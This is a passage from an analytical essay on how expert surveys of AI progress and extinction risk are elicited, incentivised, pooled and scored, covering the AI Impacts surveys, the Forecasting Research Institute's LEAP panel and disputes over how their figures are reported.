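The psychologist Dražen Prelec published a subtler scheme in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent chooses an answer and also estimates what share of the others will choose each option. Part of her score depends on how good those estimates are. The rest depends on her own choice, which earns

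ln(actual share choosing it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose the question is whether the risk of extinction is at least 10%. If 47% of researchers say yes, but on average they had predicted that 30% would, each researcher who says yes earns ln(0.47 / 0.30), or about 0.45. Each who says no earns ln(0.53 / 0.70), or about −0.28.

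Honesty pays because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A worried researcher will usually expect more of her colleagues to be worried than an unworried researcher would, so she should expect her own view to be more common than people predict on average. If everyone else reasons this way and answers honestly, she gains nothing by lying.

This method rewards agreement with the majority less than reciprocal scoring does, since an answer gets no extra points for being popular if everyone expects it to be. But it still penalizes any view that is rarer than people think. If 5% of researchers hold a view and the average prediction was 10%, each of them scores ln(5/10), or about −0.69, however good their reasons. A researcher who knows that her colleagues overestimate how many people are worried therefore has a motive to hide her own worry.

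Neither scheme tests whether a forecast is right. Prelec's is designed to reward sincerity, so a sincere answer can score well even if the respondent made it up a moment earlier. Reciprocal scoring may encourage more thought if respondents expect the other group to be thinking too.

### What happens to answers when accuracy pays

The clearest evidence that pay changes answers comes from American politics. Democrats and Republicans often disagree about plain facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. When John Bullock and colleagues offered some people a small payment for each correct answer, the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. When people could also earn a smaller amount for saying they didn't know, it shrank by about 80%. Markus Prior and colleagues found a similar effect on questions about the economy.

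Apparently many people had been giving expressive answers, which state a loyalty or a feeling as a factual claim. For example, a Republican who says unemployment rose under a Democratic president may know it fell but want to say the president was bad.

Some answers to the AI Impacts survey could be expressive. One researcher might type 30% for extinction because she wants governments to act, and another might type 0% because he is tired of the subject. Both could have considered beliefs that differ from the answers they gave.

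Money doesn't remove every error, however. Adam Berinsky gave Americans reasons other than money to answer honestly about political rumors, and found little sign that those who endorsed the rumors were only pretending to believe them. Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to problems that usually produce biased judgments, including anchoring. The students spent about 40% longer, but their answers improved slightly or not at all. If anchoring explains the 17-year gap between the two formats for dating HLMI, most of the gap might remain even with larger payments.

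Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked more than 2,000 psychologists about their own questionable research practices. The researchers told some of the psychologists that truthful answers would earn a larger donation to charity, calculated with the Bayesian truth serum. This group admitted to more misconduct than the others, especially to the practices they found hardest to defend. The experiment shows that researchers shade their answers, but it provides little evidence about forecasts because the psychologists were reporting things they already knew about themselves.

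No one seems to have randomly assigned AI researchers to receive either flat pay or pay based on accuracy for the same forecasts. The AI Impacts trial compared payment with no payment, and its purpose was to raise the response rate.

The closest evidence comes from comparing how well different groups forecast AI benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a project that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Forecasters competing for prize money on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers also underestimated it at first, but had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low. Because the prizes weren't randomly assigned, the comparison can't show what effect they had, but they weren't enough to make the Hypermind forecasts accurate.

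### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month and pays them for accuracy. The institute plans to continue it for at least three years.

Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. About 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters also took part. This is a much broader group than the AI Impacts sample. Of the LEAP experts, 28% had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among those the institute had originally planned to invite. The institute gives these experts less weight to correct for this, and says that doing so barely changes the main results.

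An expert earns a flat $2,000 a year for completing every survey, or about $167 per survey, and a superforecaster earns half as much. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, which it calculates with proper scoring rules, and for the best written explanations, which human judges and language models choose.

The median expert spends 44 minutes on five or six questions, or about eight minutes a question, compared with well under a minute for each number in the AI Impacts survey. The institute also supplies background information and past data for each question. The extra care could come from the prizes, the higher flat fee, the written explanations or the kind of person who joins such a panel, and we can't separate these effects with this design.

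Because the panel keeps its members, the institute can also see how individuals change their minds, which the AI Impacts waves mostly can't show. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth survey, from April and May 2026. That survey repeated a question from the first one, which asked people to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" and level 8 a technology of the century. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Among all participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

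The forecasts look fairly stable, and random answers would have changed much more. But counting a change of one level as stable is generous. The experts' average in 2026 was only 0.8 levels above the public's, so a person could move from a typical public forecast to a typical expert one and still count as stable. There was also plenty of news about AI during the nine months, which could justify some of the changes.

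Even a careful forecast can quickly become outdated. The same survey asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

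### A share of votes reported as a probability

The first survey described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive work and much physical work. According to the white paper of 10 November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario, and a 28% chance for the "slow" one.

The survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, who blogs on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that this percentage isn't the scenario's probability. Bouchard compared it to a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, which doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

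Three experts with very different beliefs could give nearly the same answer to the panel's question:

- One thinks there is a 22% chance of rapid progress, and that it would be so obvious that all panelists would agree, while otherwise none would choose it.
- Another is sure that progress will be mixed, and that 22% of the panel will call it rapid.
- A third puts the chance of rapid progress at only 10%, expects 80% of the panel to recognize it if it comes, and expects 15% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 15, or 21.5%.

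If prizes depend on squared error, each expert should state the average share, but only the first expert's number is also her probability of rapid progress. One superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misread the question, and others probably had too.

The institute used this odd wording because it can't award prizes without an agreed outcome, and people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has advanced. The panel's own vote provides that outcome. Replying to Bouchard, one of the white paper's authors accepted that some find this approach unintuitive but said "it allows us to incentivize this question". To pay for accuracy, the institute therefore replaced the question readers cared about with a related one that it could score.

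The author first defended reporting the results as probabilities, but agreed to add that each scenario was only the "best matching" of three. After further criticism, including from the blogger titotal, the institute had changed the text by 2 December. In the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The error affected one of 18 questions, though a prominent one.

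The institute has since asked other experts directly for their own probabilities of the three scenarios (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). People from the AI industry and AI policy gave the rapid scenario 16% on average, economists 14% and superforecasters 13%. All three are below 23%, as we would expect if many panelists had answered like the third expert. But the people and the dates differ, so this is only weak evidence.

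Bouchard also worried about anchoring, because even the slow scenario included household robots that unload dishwashers and AI that does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. An expert who expected less had no lower option. The author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The institute doesn't appear to have published results from the panel's framing tests, and its summary of the eighth survey contains none.

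Summaries that differ from the survey questions still draw complaints. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that the institute's blog post on the fifth survey left out nuances that were in the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter, because it sells superforecasters' predictions and the disputed passage was about when AI would beat superforecasters.

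### Comparing 2050 with 2042

In the eighth survey, the median expert gave 2050 as the year of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 2024 AI Impacts survey gave 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), according to Portfolio. These dates are for different events, so the gap between them doesn't show that experts become more cautious when they take longer and stand to win prizes.

| | AI Impacts, HLMI | LEAP, AGI |
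|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | December 2024 | April–May 2026 |
| Work covered | Every task, including physical ones | Non-physical occupations only |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile, on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in each occupation |
| Cost | Cheaper than human workers | Up to five times the cost of human labor |
| What must happen | Such machines are feasible | A commercial system exists, and most panelists agree that it qualifies |
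| Assumption | Science continues without major disruption | The panel's agreement comes before 2100 |
| How the date arises | The average curve reaches 50% | The median of the years that experts gave |

The definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, which should make AGI arrive earlier than HLMI. It also requires a product on the market and a majority of the panel, which should make AGI arrive later, and the comparison with top professionals may do the same.

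The assumption in the sixth row affects the arithmetic most. The median expert put the chance that most panelists will agree on AGI before 2100 at 80%, and the experts' median date of 2050 for a 50% chance assumes that they will. That implies an overall chance of about 40% by 2050. On the same condition, the experts' median date for a 75% chance was 2065. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast and draw a straight line between them, the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. The gap with HLMI is then about 15 years instead of 8, and the AI Impacts date for FAOL, 2098, is about 40 years after the experts' date.

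The institute's summary adds to the confusion. Its heading says that most experts expect AGI before 2100 but leaves out the vote. A footnote defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is not the definition in the main text. Readers who quote 2050 may therefore mean any of three events.

Accuracy pay can't have had much influence on this answer. The institute has promised at least three years of surveys, so the panel may well close two decades before anyone finds out who was right about 2050.

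## Whether pooling rescues careless answers

Nobody is likely to pay thousands of AI researchers for accuracy, or to take them through 80 hours of argument. Defenders of the AI Impacts figures can reply that this may not be necessary, because the errors in many hasty answers can cancel out. In 1906 visitors to a livestock fair in Plymouth bought tickets to guess the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton examined 787 of the tickets and found that the middle guess was within 1% of the true weight, although many guesses were far off.

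Grace and colleagues write that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate in other contexts, but they leave open how well averaging works for AI. Grace adds that researchers' predictions differ so widely that individually they must be fairly inaccurate, though the group's judgment could still be good.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that T is the true answer and write the answer of person i as

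x_i = T + b + e_i.

Here b is a bias that pushes everyone's answer in the same direction, and e_i is noise, the amount by which this person's answer differs from the others for reasons of her own. The noise averages zero over many people, and its average squared size, the variance, is σ². The mean of n answers then misses the truth by b + ē, where ē is the mean of the n noise terms. The square of this error is

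b² + 2bē + ē².

If we imagine repeating the survey many times, ē averages zero, so the middle term disappears. If the noise terms are independent of one another, ē² averages σ²/n. The expected squared error of the mean is therefore

b² + σ²/n.

A larger sample shrinks only the part that comes from noise. The bias is the same for ten people as for ten thousand.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who answered in the fixed-years format put HLMI 34 years away, and those who answered in the fixed-probabilities format put it 17 years away. Since one figure is twice the other, it is convenient to measure errors in doublings, so that an answer twice as long as the truth has an error of 1. Individual answers vary somewhat more than the one doubling between formats. In the fixed-probabilities group, the middle 70% of answers for the 50% date ran from 7 to 50 years, which corresponds to a standard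 deviation of about 1.37 doublings and a variance of about 1.87.

Now suppose that 17 years is correct and that every respondent gets the fixed-years format, so that b = 1.

| Respondents | Squared bias | Noise variance divided by n | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.87 | a factor of 3.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.19 | a factor of 2.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.019 | a factor of 2.01 |
| 1,700 | 1 | 0.0011 | a factor of 2.00 |

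About 1,700 people answered this question in 2023. Pooling that many answers nearly eliminates the noise, but the result is still twice as long as it should be, so ten respondents would do almost as well.

AI Impacts gave each format to half the sample, which helps if the two formats are biased in opposite directions. If HLMI is 24 years away, one format's estimate is about half a doubling too short and the other's is about half a doubling too long, so their average is right. If HLMI is only 10 years away, both estimates are too long, and averaging them gives a worse date than the fixed-probabilities format alone. We can't tell from the survey which is the case.

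The noise also has to be independent across researchers. They read the same news and watch the same demonstrations, so if a striking new chatbot makes one of them too optimistic this month, it probably does the same to others. If each person's noise has variance σ² and any two people's noise has correlation ρ, the mean of n answers has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. With ρ = 0.1, the mean of even a very large sample is no more precise than the mean of ten independent answers.

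Pooling helps with careless answers only when their errors tend to cancel out. If respondents answer from whichever considerations happen to come to mind, as Zaller and Feldman suppose, one person's forgotten obstacle offsets another's forgotten breakthrough, and the average draws on far more considerations than any one person used. But if many people type 5% because it sounds moderate, the average keeps their error. Even random answers can bias the average, because uniformly random numbers between 0 and 100 average about 50, which is far too high for a rare event.

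### How three answers become a curve

AI Impacts can't simply average the dates, because half of the respondents gave probabilities instead. It first turns each person's three pairs of year and probability into a curve that covers every year. For this it uses the gamma distribution, in which the probability density of an event happening t years from now is

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k).

The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. Software then looks for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences in probability between the curve and the three answers.

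Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which are also the median answers for her question format. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years gives 10%, 50% and 88% for those dates, nearly matching her answers. It also gives 58% for 2047, a year she never mentioned.

A colleague with the fixed-years format enters 10%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years. His curve gives about 33% for 2047, so the average of the two curves in that year is about 46%. AI Impacts averages all respondents' curves this way for every year and reads the headline date off the result. One advantage of averaging probabilities instead of dates is that an answer of "never" adds roughly zero to each year's average, whereas a single "never" would make an average date meaningless.

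The fit isn't always this good. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that when the software can't match all three, it often matches two and barely accounts for the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which makes the odds several hundred times higher. He judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the responses he checked, but the pooled curve hardly changed when he used a better fitting rule.

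### Beyond the last year asked about

About half of the sample got the fixed-years format, in which the last date for giving a probability of HLMI was 2063, 40 years out. The published date of 2047 falls inside that period, so the fitted curve mainly fills gaps between answers. For FAOL, the last date was 2073, but the published date is 2116. AI Impacts therefore gets everything after 2073 for these respondents from the shape of the curve.

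That shape can make a large difference for one person. The median fixed-years answers for FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. The three standard families of curve below would almost perfectly fit someone who gave exactly those answers.

| Curve | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.6% | 2% | 10% | 2165 |
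| Gamma | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 2181 |
| Lognormal | 0.4% | 2% | 10% | 2252 |

Nothing she typed could tell us which is right. She might not recognize any of these dates as her own opinion.

Every such curve also eventually climbs to 100%, because it assumes the event will happen in some future year. Suppose a researcher thinks there is only a 40% chance that FAOL ever happens, and types 7%, 13% and 30% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 1 and θ = 140 fits these answers almost exactly and reaches 50% in about 2120, but her own probability never exceeds 40%. The fixed-years format gave her no way to report this, whereas the fixed-probabilities format at least let people type "never".

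Adamczewski tried several families of curve, including one of his own design that passes through all three points, and none of them changed the pooled result much. He writes that he doesn't fully understand why. Part of the reason may be that opinions on FAOL are extremely polarized. In 2080 and 2100, many of the individual curves are close to 0% and many others close to 100%, so moving each curve a little barely changes the average. The small differences between families are reassuring about the choice of gamma curves, but they don't test the assumption, shared by all the families, that the probability must eventually reach 100%.

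Polarization is also a problem for the comparison with the ox, because the guesses of Galton's visitors clustered around one weight. If half of the researchers think FAOL is nearly certain by some year and the other half think it is nearly impossible, the 50% average describes nobody's view, and it isn't obvious that the truth lies between the two groups.

### A different headline from the same answers

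In December 2024 Ben Weinstein-Raun announced Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Adamczewski made four changes: he showed how widely respondents disagreed, combined the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, took the median of the individual curves instead of the mean, and replaced the gamma curves with his own.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
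|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, his curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The gamma row for FAOL comes from Adamczewski's own run of the earlier method, and its date is six years before the published 2116. The mean gives a date as late as 2843 because it can't reach 80% until the sceptics' curves rise. If a quarter of the curves are still near zero, the average can't exceed about 75%, however sure everyone else is. Once more than half of the curves are high, the sceptics' curves don't affect the median.

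In the early years, a few high probabilities pull the mean above the median, so the median curve starts later than the mean curve and then overtakes it. This steeper rise also makes the median forecast look more confident. It goes from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI under the older method.

Adamczewski says that taking the median has a high impact on the numbers and that he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one pools probabilities or years. He would have liked to consider the geometric mean of odds, which responds more strongly to extreme answers. If one forecaster's answer drops from 1% to 0.1% while another's stays at 10%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. However, the geometric mean of odds fails if anyone answers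 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

The new 50% date is 26 years later than the familiar 2047, though it is based on no new answers. Merging HLMI with FAOL probably accounts for much of the difference. AI Impacts' earlier charts drew a narrow 95% confidence band around the average curve. Grace and colleagues explain that the band became thinner in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because researchers agreed more. In the formula above, the band reflects σ²/n but leaves out b. Adamczewski's chart instead shows the middle half of the respondents' curves, which ranges from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048 and from 25% to 100% by 2103.

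### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

The only way to measure the bias is to wait and see what happens. Besides distant milestones, the 2016 wave asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as winning at poker or folding laundry. Patrick Levermore checked these forecasts in early 2023 and concluded in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023) that the researchers "did a fairly good job". He used the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, so he compared forecasts for the first five and a half years with what AI had publicly achieved a year later.

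| Task | Median years to a 50% chance, asked in 2016 | Achieved by February 2023, in Levermore's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | No |
| Sort very long lists | 5 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 5.5 | No |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 10 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 | Yes |
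| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | No |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 50 | No |

Levermore estimated that the researchers expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and judged that 10 were. He calculated their average Brier score as 0.21, where lower is better and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, their score would have been 0.26 or 0.27 (his post gives both), and if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, it would have been 0.29. So they judged the overall pace of progress reasonably well.

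It is less clear that the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and so gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored about 0.21. Working from Levermore's table, I calculate that shuffling the forecasts at random among the tasks gives an average score of about 0.27, and that roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the researchers did. Levermore tried a single shuffle, which scored 0.31 and so exaggerates how much better than chance the researchers did. The forecasts show some sign of skill in telling easy tasks from hard ones, but with 32 tasks the evidence is not strong.

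The score also depends on a few debatable verdicts. Levermore's first version gave 0.19, which rose to 0.21 after he reconsidered two tasks. Changing the verdict on a task with a 10% forecast from infeasible to feasible raises the average by 0.8/32, or 0.025. Levermore decided that AI could not yet write a history essay that would earn high marks at school, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares the same forecasts with events, dates that achievement to 2023. Changing this one verdict would raise the score to about 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% throughout.

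Levermore thinks that AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. We would expect random errors to be scattered over all kinds of task, so a shared bias about each area fits this pattern better. A larger survey would have had the same bias.

A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* called the forecasts from the 2022 wave "total garbage". According to the commenter, researchers put several tasks about five years away that ChatGPT achieved within months, and at least one that AI had clearly already achieved. If the commenter is right about that last task, some respondents either hadn't kept up with their field or hadn't read the question carefully.

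### Ten years later

Levermore's table also shows that the median date for a 50% chance was exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 tasks, including beating the fastest runners in a 5-kilometer race with a two-legged robot, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, writing Python code and composing a hit song. It is hard to believe that well-informed researchers, answering independently, would give such different tasks the same median date. "Ten years" looks like a stock answer for anything that seems neither close nor remote.

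A stock answer of this kind would also move later as time passed. Someone who always says ten years would answer 2026 in 2016 and 2033 in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare with the 2016 wave had later dates in the newer surveys. Honest disappointment with robots and game-playing systems could produce the same shift, so this is only weak evidence of stock answers.

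The ten-year forecasts reached their end date in 2026, but nobody seems to have published a full scoring yet. If the 50% dates were well calibrated, seven or eight of the 15 tasks should now be feasible. Levermore had already counted six in early 2023, all involving language, code, speech or video. The final count will probably be above half, which would mean researchers were somewhat too cautious about these tasks.

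Scoring the 2016 answers could also show which question format was closer to the truth. One group gave ten years as the time until AI had a 50% chance of being able to write a top-forty hit. The other group, asked about fixed years, put the chance within ten years at only 27.5%. Levermore could not score the fixed-years answers because their first date, 2026, had not arrived. Someone could now score both groups on the same tasks and estimate each format's bias. The result might help decide how much weight each format deserves in the HLMI date, assuming that the bias for "every task" resembles the bias for songs and races.

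### Novels before theorems

Forecasts of the order in which machines will master tasks are easier to check than forecasts of exact dates. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. The 2016 medians had the same gap, with a bestseller in 2046 and theorems in 2066.

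The gap may have felt natural because of what AI could visibly do at the time. Among respondents in the fixed-probabilities format, the date for the bestseller moved about 6 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 waves, when chatbots that wrote fluent prose had just become famous. The date for the theorems did not move, although the margin of error was about 7 years either way. Fluent chatbots are a reason to expect novels sooner, and perhaps mathematics too, since a proof is also a text, but few respondents seem to have made the inference about mathematics.

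Grace and colleagues cite an April 2024 report which found that AI still trailed people in competition mathematics, then note that three months later Google DeepMind's AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AI has since advanced so quickly in mathematics that a gap of 20 years looks far too long, and AI may well prove the theorems before it writes the bestseller.

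The forecast is hard to score formally because both milestones are hard to date. The mathematics milestone requires a system that "routinely and autonomously" proves theorems good enough for top journals, and that thinks of the theorems too, so one proof with human help isn't enough. The novel has to be good enough to reach the bestseller list, which depends heavily on the author's name, publicity and luck, so a mediocre machine-written novel could make the list while a better one didn't. But the forecast put the two events decades apart, so a scorer who was off by a few years on each could still tell whether the order was right.

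Thousands of researchers shared the impression that mathematics was much harder for machines than fiction, and the pooled forecast reproduced it accurately. If the predicted order turns out to be wrong, the error will have come from that impression, not from averaging.

### Short-range questions in the Persuasion Tournament

Unlike the AI Impacts respondents, the participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had months to think, so their record tests careful answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Those 38 questions covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI, including scores on AI benchmarks.

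Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. This is surprising whether one expected superforecasters to be generally more accurate or expected years of specialist work to help. In the tournament's largest disagreement, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and experts put it at 3%. The groups' similar accuracy on the questions resolved so far gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

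Forecasters with no obvious reason to guess carelessly have also made shared errors. The tournament's superforecasters underestimated short-term progress in AI, and the LEAP panel probably did too.

### Accuracy and extinction

Levermore warns that success on near-term questions may not predict success on distant ones, and says he found no evidence either way. Extinction forecasts are also hard to judge because the outcome may barely distinguish between them. Suppose humanity is still here in 2100. Someone who had put the risk from AI at 3% would have given this a probability of 97%, and someone who had said 0.38% would have given it 99.62%. Survival would therefore favor the lower forecast by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Between forecasts of 5% and one in 15 million, the factor would still be only about 1.05, so even 77 years of waiting would hardly settle that dispute.

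Averaging also assumes that everyone is estimating the same quantity from slightly different perspectives, and it is unclear what that quantity, T in the formula, would be for such a question. The ox had a weight, and HLMI will have an arrival date if anybody builds it. Human extinction will either happen or not, so respondents would be estimating the probability a well-informed person would give, and well-informed people disagree about that probability by a factor of hundreds.

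Short-range scores still have some use. If researchers repeatedly underestimate how fast AI improves, their dates for HLMI are probably too late, and anyone whose low estimate of the risk depends on AI staying weak for a long time should raise it. A good score also shows that a person follows the field and can handle probabilities, which is some reason to take her other forecasts seriously. But an estimate of extinction also depends on whether people can control very capable AI and whether governments would step in, and no benchmark result so far has tested researchers' judgment about those questions.

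A poor score, in turn, is weak evidence that a belief was offhand. To see why, split the noise in two, and write the answer that person i gives on occasion t as

x_it = T + b + p_i + e_it.

p_i is the part of a respondent's deviation that stays the same every time she answers, and e_it is the part that changes from one occasion to the next. An offhand answer has a large e_it, since a different thought might have come to mind next month. Someone with a considered belief has a small e_it, but her p_i may be large, and she shares the bias b with everyone who learned from the same textbooks. Averaging over many people removes both p_i and e_it but leaves b. The pooled answer could therefore be excellent or badly wrong, whether or not the respondents had considered beliefs.

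Suppose a researcher in 2016 predicted that machines would need 50 years to prove theorems, because they lost track of long arguments and had few formal proofs to learn from. If machines do it within 15 years, she will have been wrong by decades, though she could have explained her reasons to anyone who asked. A colleague who typed "ten years" for all 32 tasks would be only about five years off on theorems and would look like a much better forecaster. He would also have been right that AI could write simple Python by 2026. To find out which of them had thought about theorems, one would have to ask them both again a few weeks later, or ask them for their reasons.

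## Forecasts or a record of opinion

People cite the survey's answers to support quite different claims. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view in the AI Impacts survey as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", provided that we keep building it. He was speaking on TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State (*The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, and it didn't include the condition that anyone would keep building.

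Scher was describing researchers' opinions, but his audience presumably cared more about whether the danger is real, so many of them probably took his statement as a forecast.

### Four claims

People cite the survey for at least four claims, and each requires something different of the answers.

| Claim | Accuracy | Considered belief | Honest reporting | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe | Essential | Useful only if it makes forecasts better | Needed, unless the distortions cancel out | The number should survive any change that doesn't alter the question |
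| Researchers believe that the chance is about 5% | Irrelevant | Essential | Essential | The same |
| Researchers do not rule a catastrophe out | Irrelevant | They would still not say zero after thinking about it | Needed | The answers only have to stay clear of zero |
| Researchers' concern is rising or falling | Irrelevant | Not needed for a change of mood, but needed for a change of mind | Any exaggeration has to stay constant | Any effect of the wording has to stay constant |

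Of the claims drawn from the survey, only the forecast doesn't need a representative sample. If ten actuaries had a better record of forecasting such questions than 2,778 AI researchers, we should prefer the actuaries' estimate. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, and the researchers' mixed record on short-term AI tasks is a poor substitute.

A claim about what researchers believe needs a sample that resembles the field. Grace reports that women replied at about 66% of the average rate in 2023 and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but only about one in ten of the people invited were women. People who had studied in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for both differences would probably change the results little. The bigger problem is whether the answers reflect considered beliefs,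 since only about 41% of respondents said they had thought enough to have their own views on the social impacts of such machines.

Showing that researchers don't rule out a catastrophe requires much less evidence. A respondent who answered 5% might have answered 1% or 10% on another day, but none of these is zero. Respondents were also willing to answer zero, since 36% did so for extremely good outcomes, extremely bad outcomes or both, so at least 64% gave extremely bad outcomes some probability.

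However, researchers can give an outcome some chance without being worried about it. Grace and colleagues report that 48% of the "net optimists", who thought good outcomes from HLMI likelier than bad ones, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Net optimists were 68% of the sample, so these respondents were about a third of everyone surveyed. They were also more than half of the 57.8% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so a journalist who describes that 57.8% as researchers who fear AI is mostly describing people who thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones.

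### Why AI Impacts publishes guesses

Grace thinks even rough estimates are worth publishing, partly because people have often assumed or said that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to relax. She argues that even uncertain guesses disprove it and are a reason to investigate the danger seriously.

This argument seems right, and it holds despite most of the problems with wording and rounding. It doesn't show that the typical researcher is worried, but refuting the claim that nobody is worried doesn't require that.

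Her other argument is that governments can't avoid guessing, so they may as well use stated guesses. If a minister leaves AI unregulated but would have acted on a 20% chance of catastrophe, she is assuming that the chance is lower, even if she says she has made no forecast.

That is a good reason to collect guesses, but a weaker reason to choose AI researchers' guesses in particular. The minister could ask superforecasters instead, and would probably get a much lower number. Nobody knows which group is better at this kind of question, so the minister has to guess which one to trust.

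### Probabilities without a basis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using any probability of extinction from AI in policy, whoever supplies it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of arriving at a probability: counting similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents; calculating from a theory, as astronomers can for an asteroid whose path is known; and asking people for their judgment.

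They argue that no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to base an estimate on, and that no theory of AI yields a probability. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, and nobody can check their skill at predicting events this rare. They also think that a democratic government must justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that an estimate nobody can explain isn't a justification. They would prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

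Many policies, such as defending computer systems against attack and watching for engineered viruses, would be sensible even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. But a long halt to frontier training makes little sense unless the risk is substantial. Someone who rejects a halt because the danger is too speculative has also judged its probability, even if she never puts a number on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people who want to impose a restriction must justify it, so doubt is a reason to leave things alone. Someone more worried could say that the companies building the technology must show that it is safe. No survey can settle who should bear the burden of proof, however well AI Impacts words the questions. Grace and the two critics disagree less about the numbers, since she also advises against acting on the exact figures.

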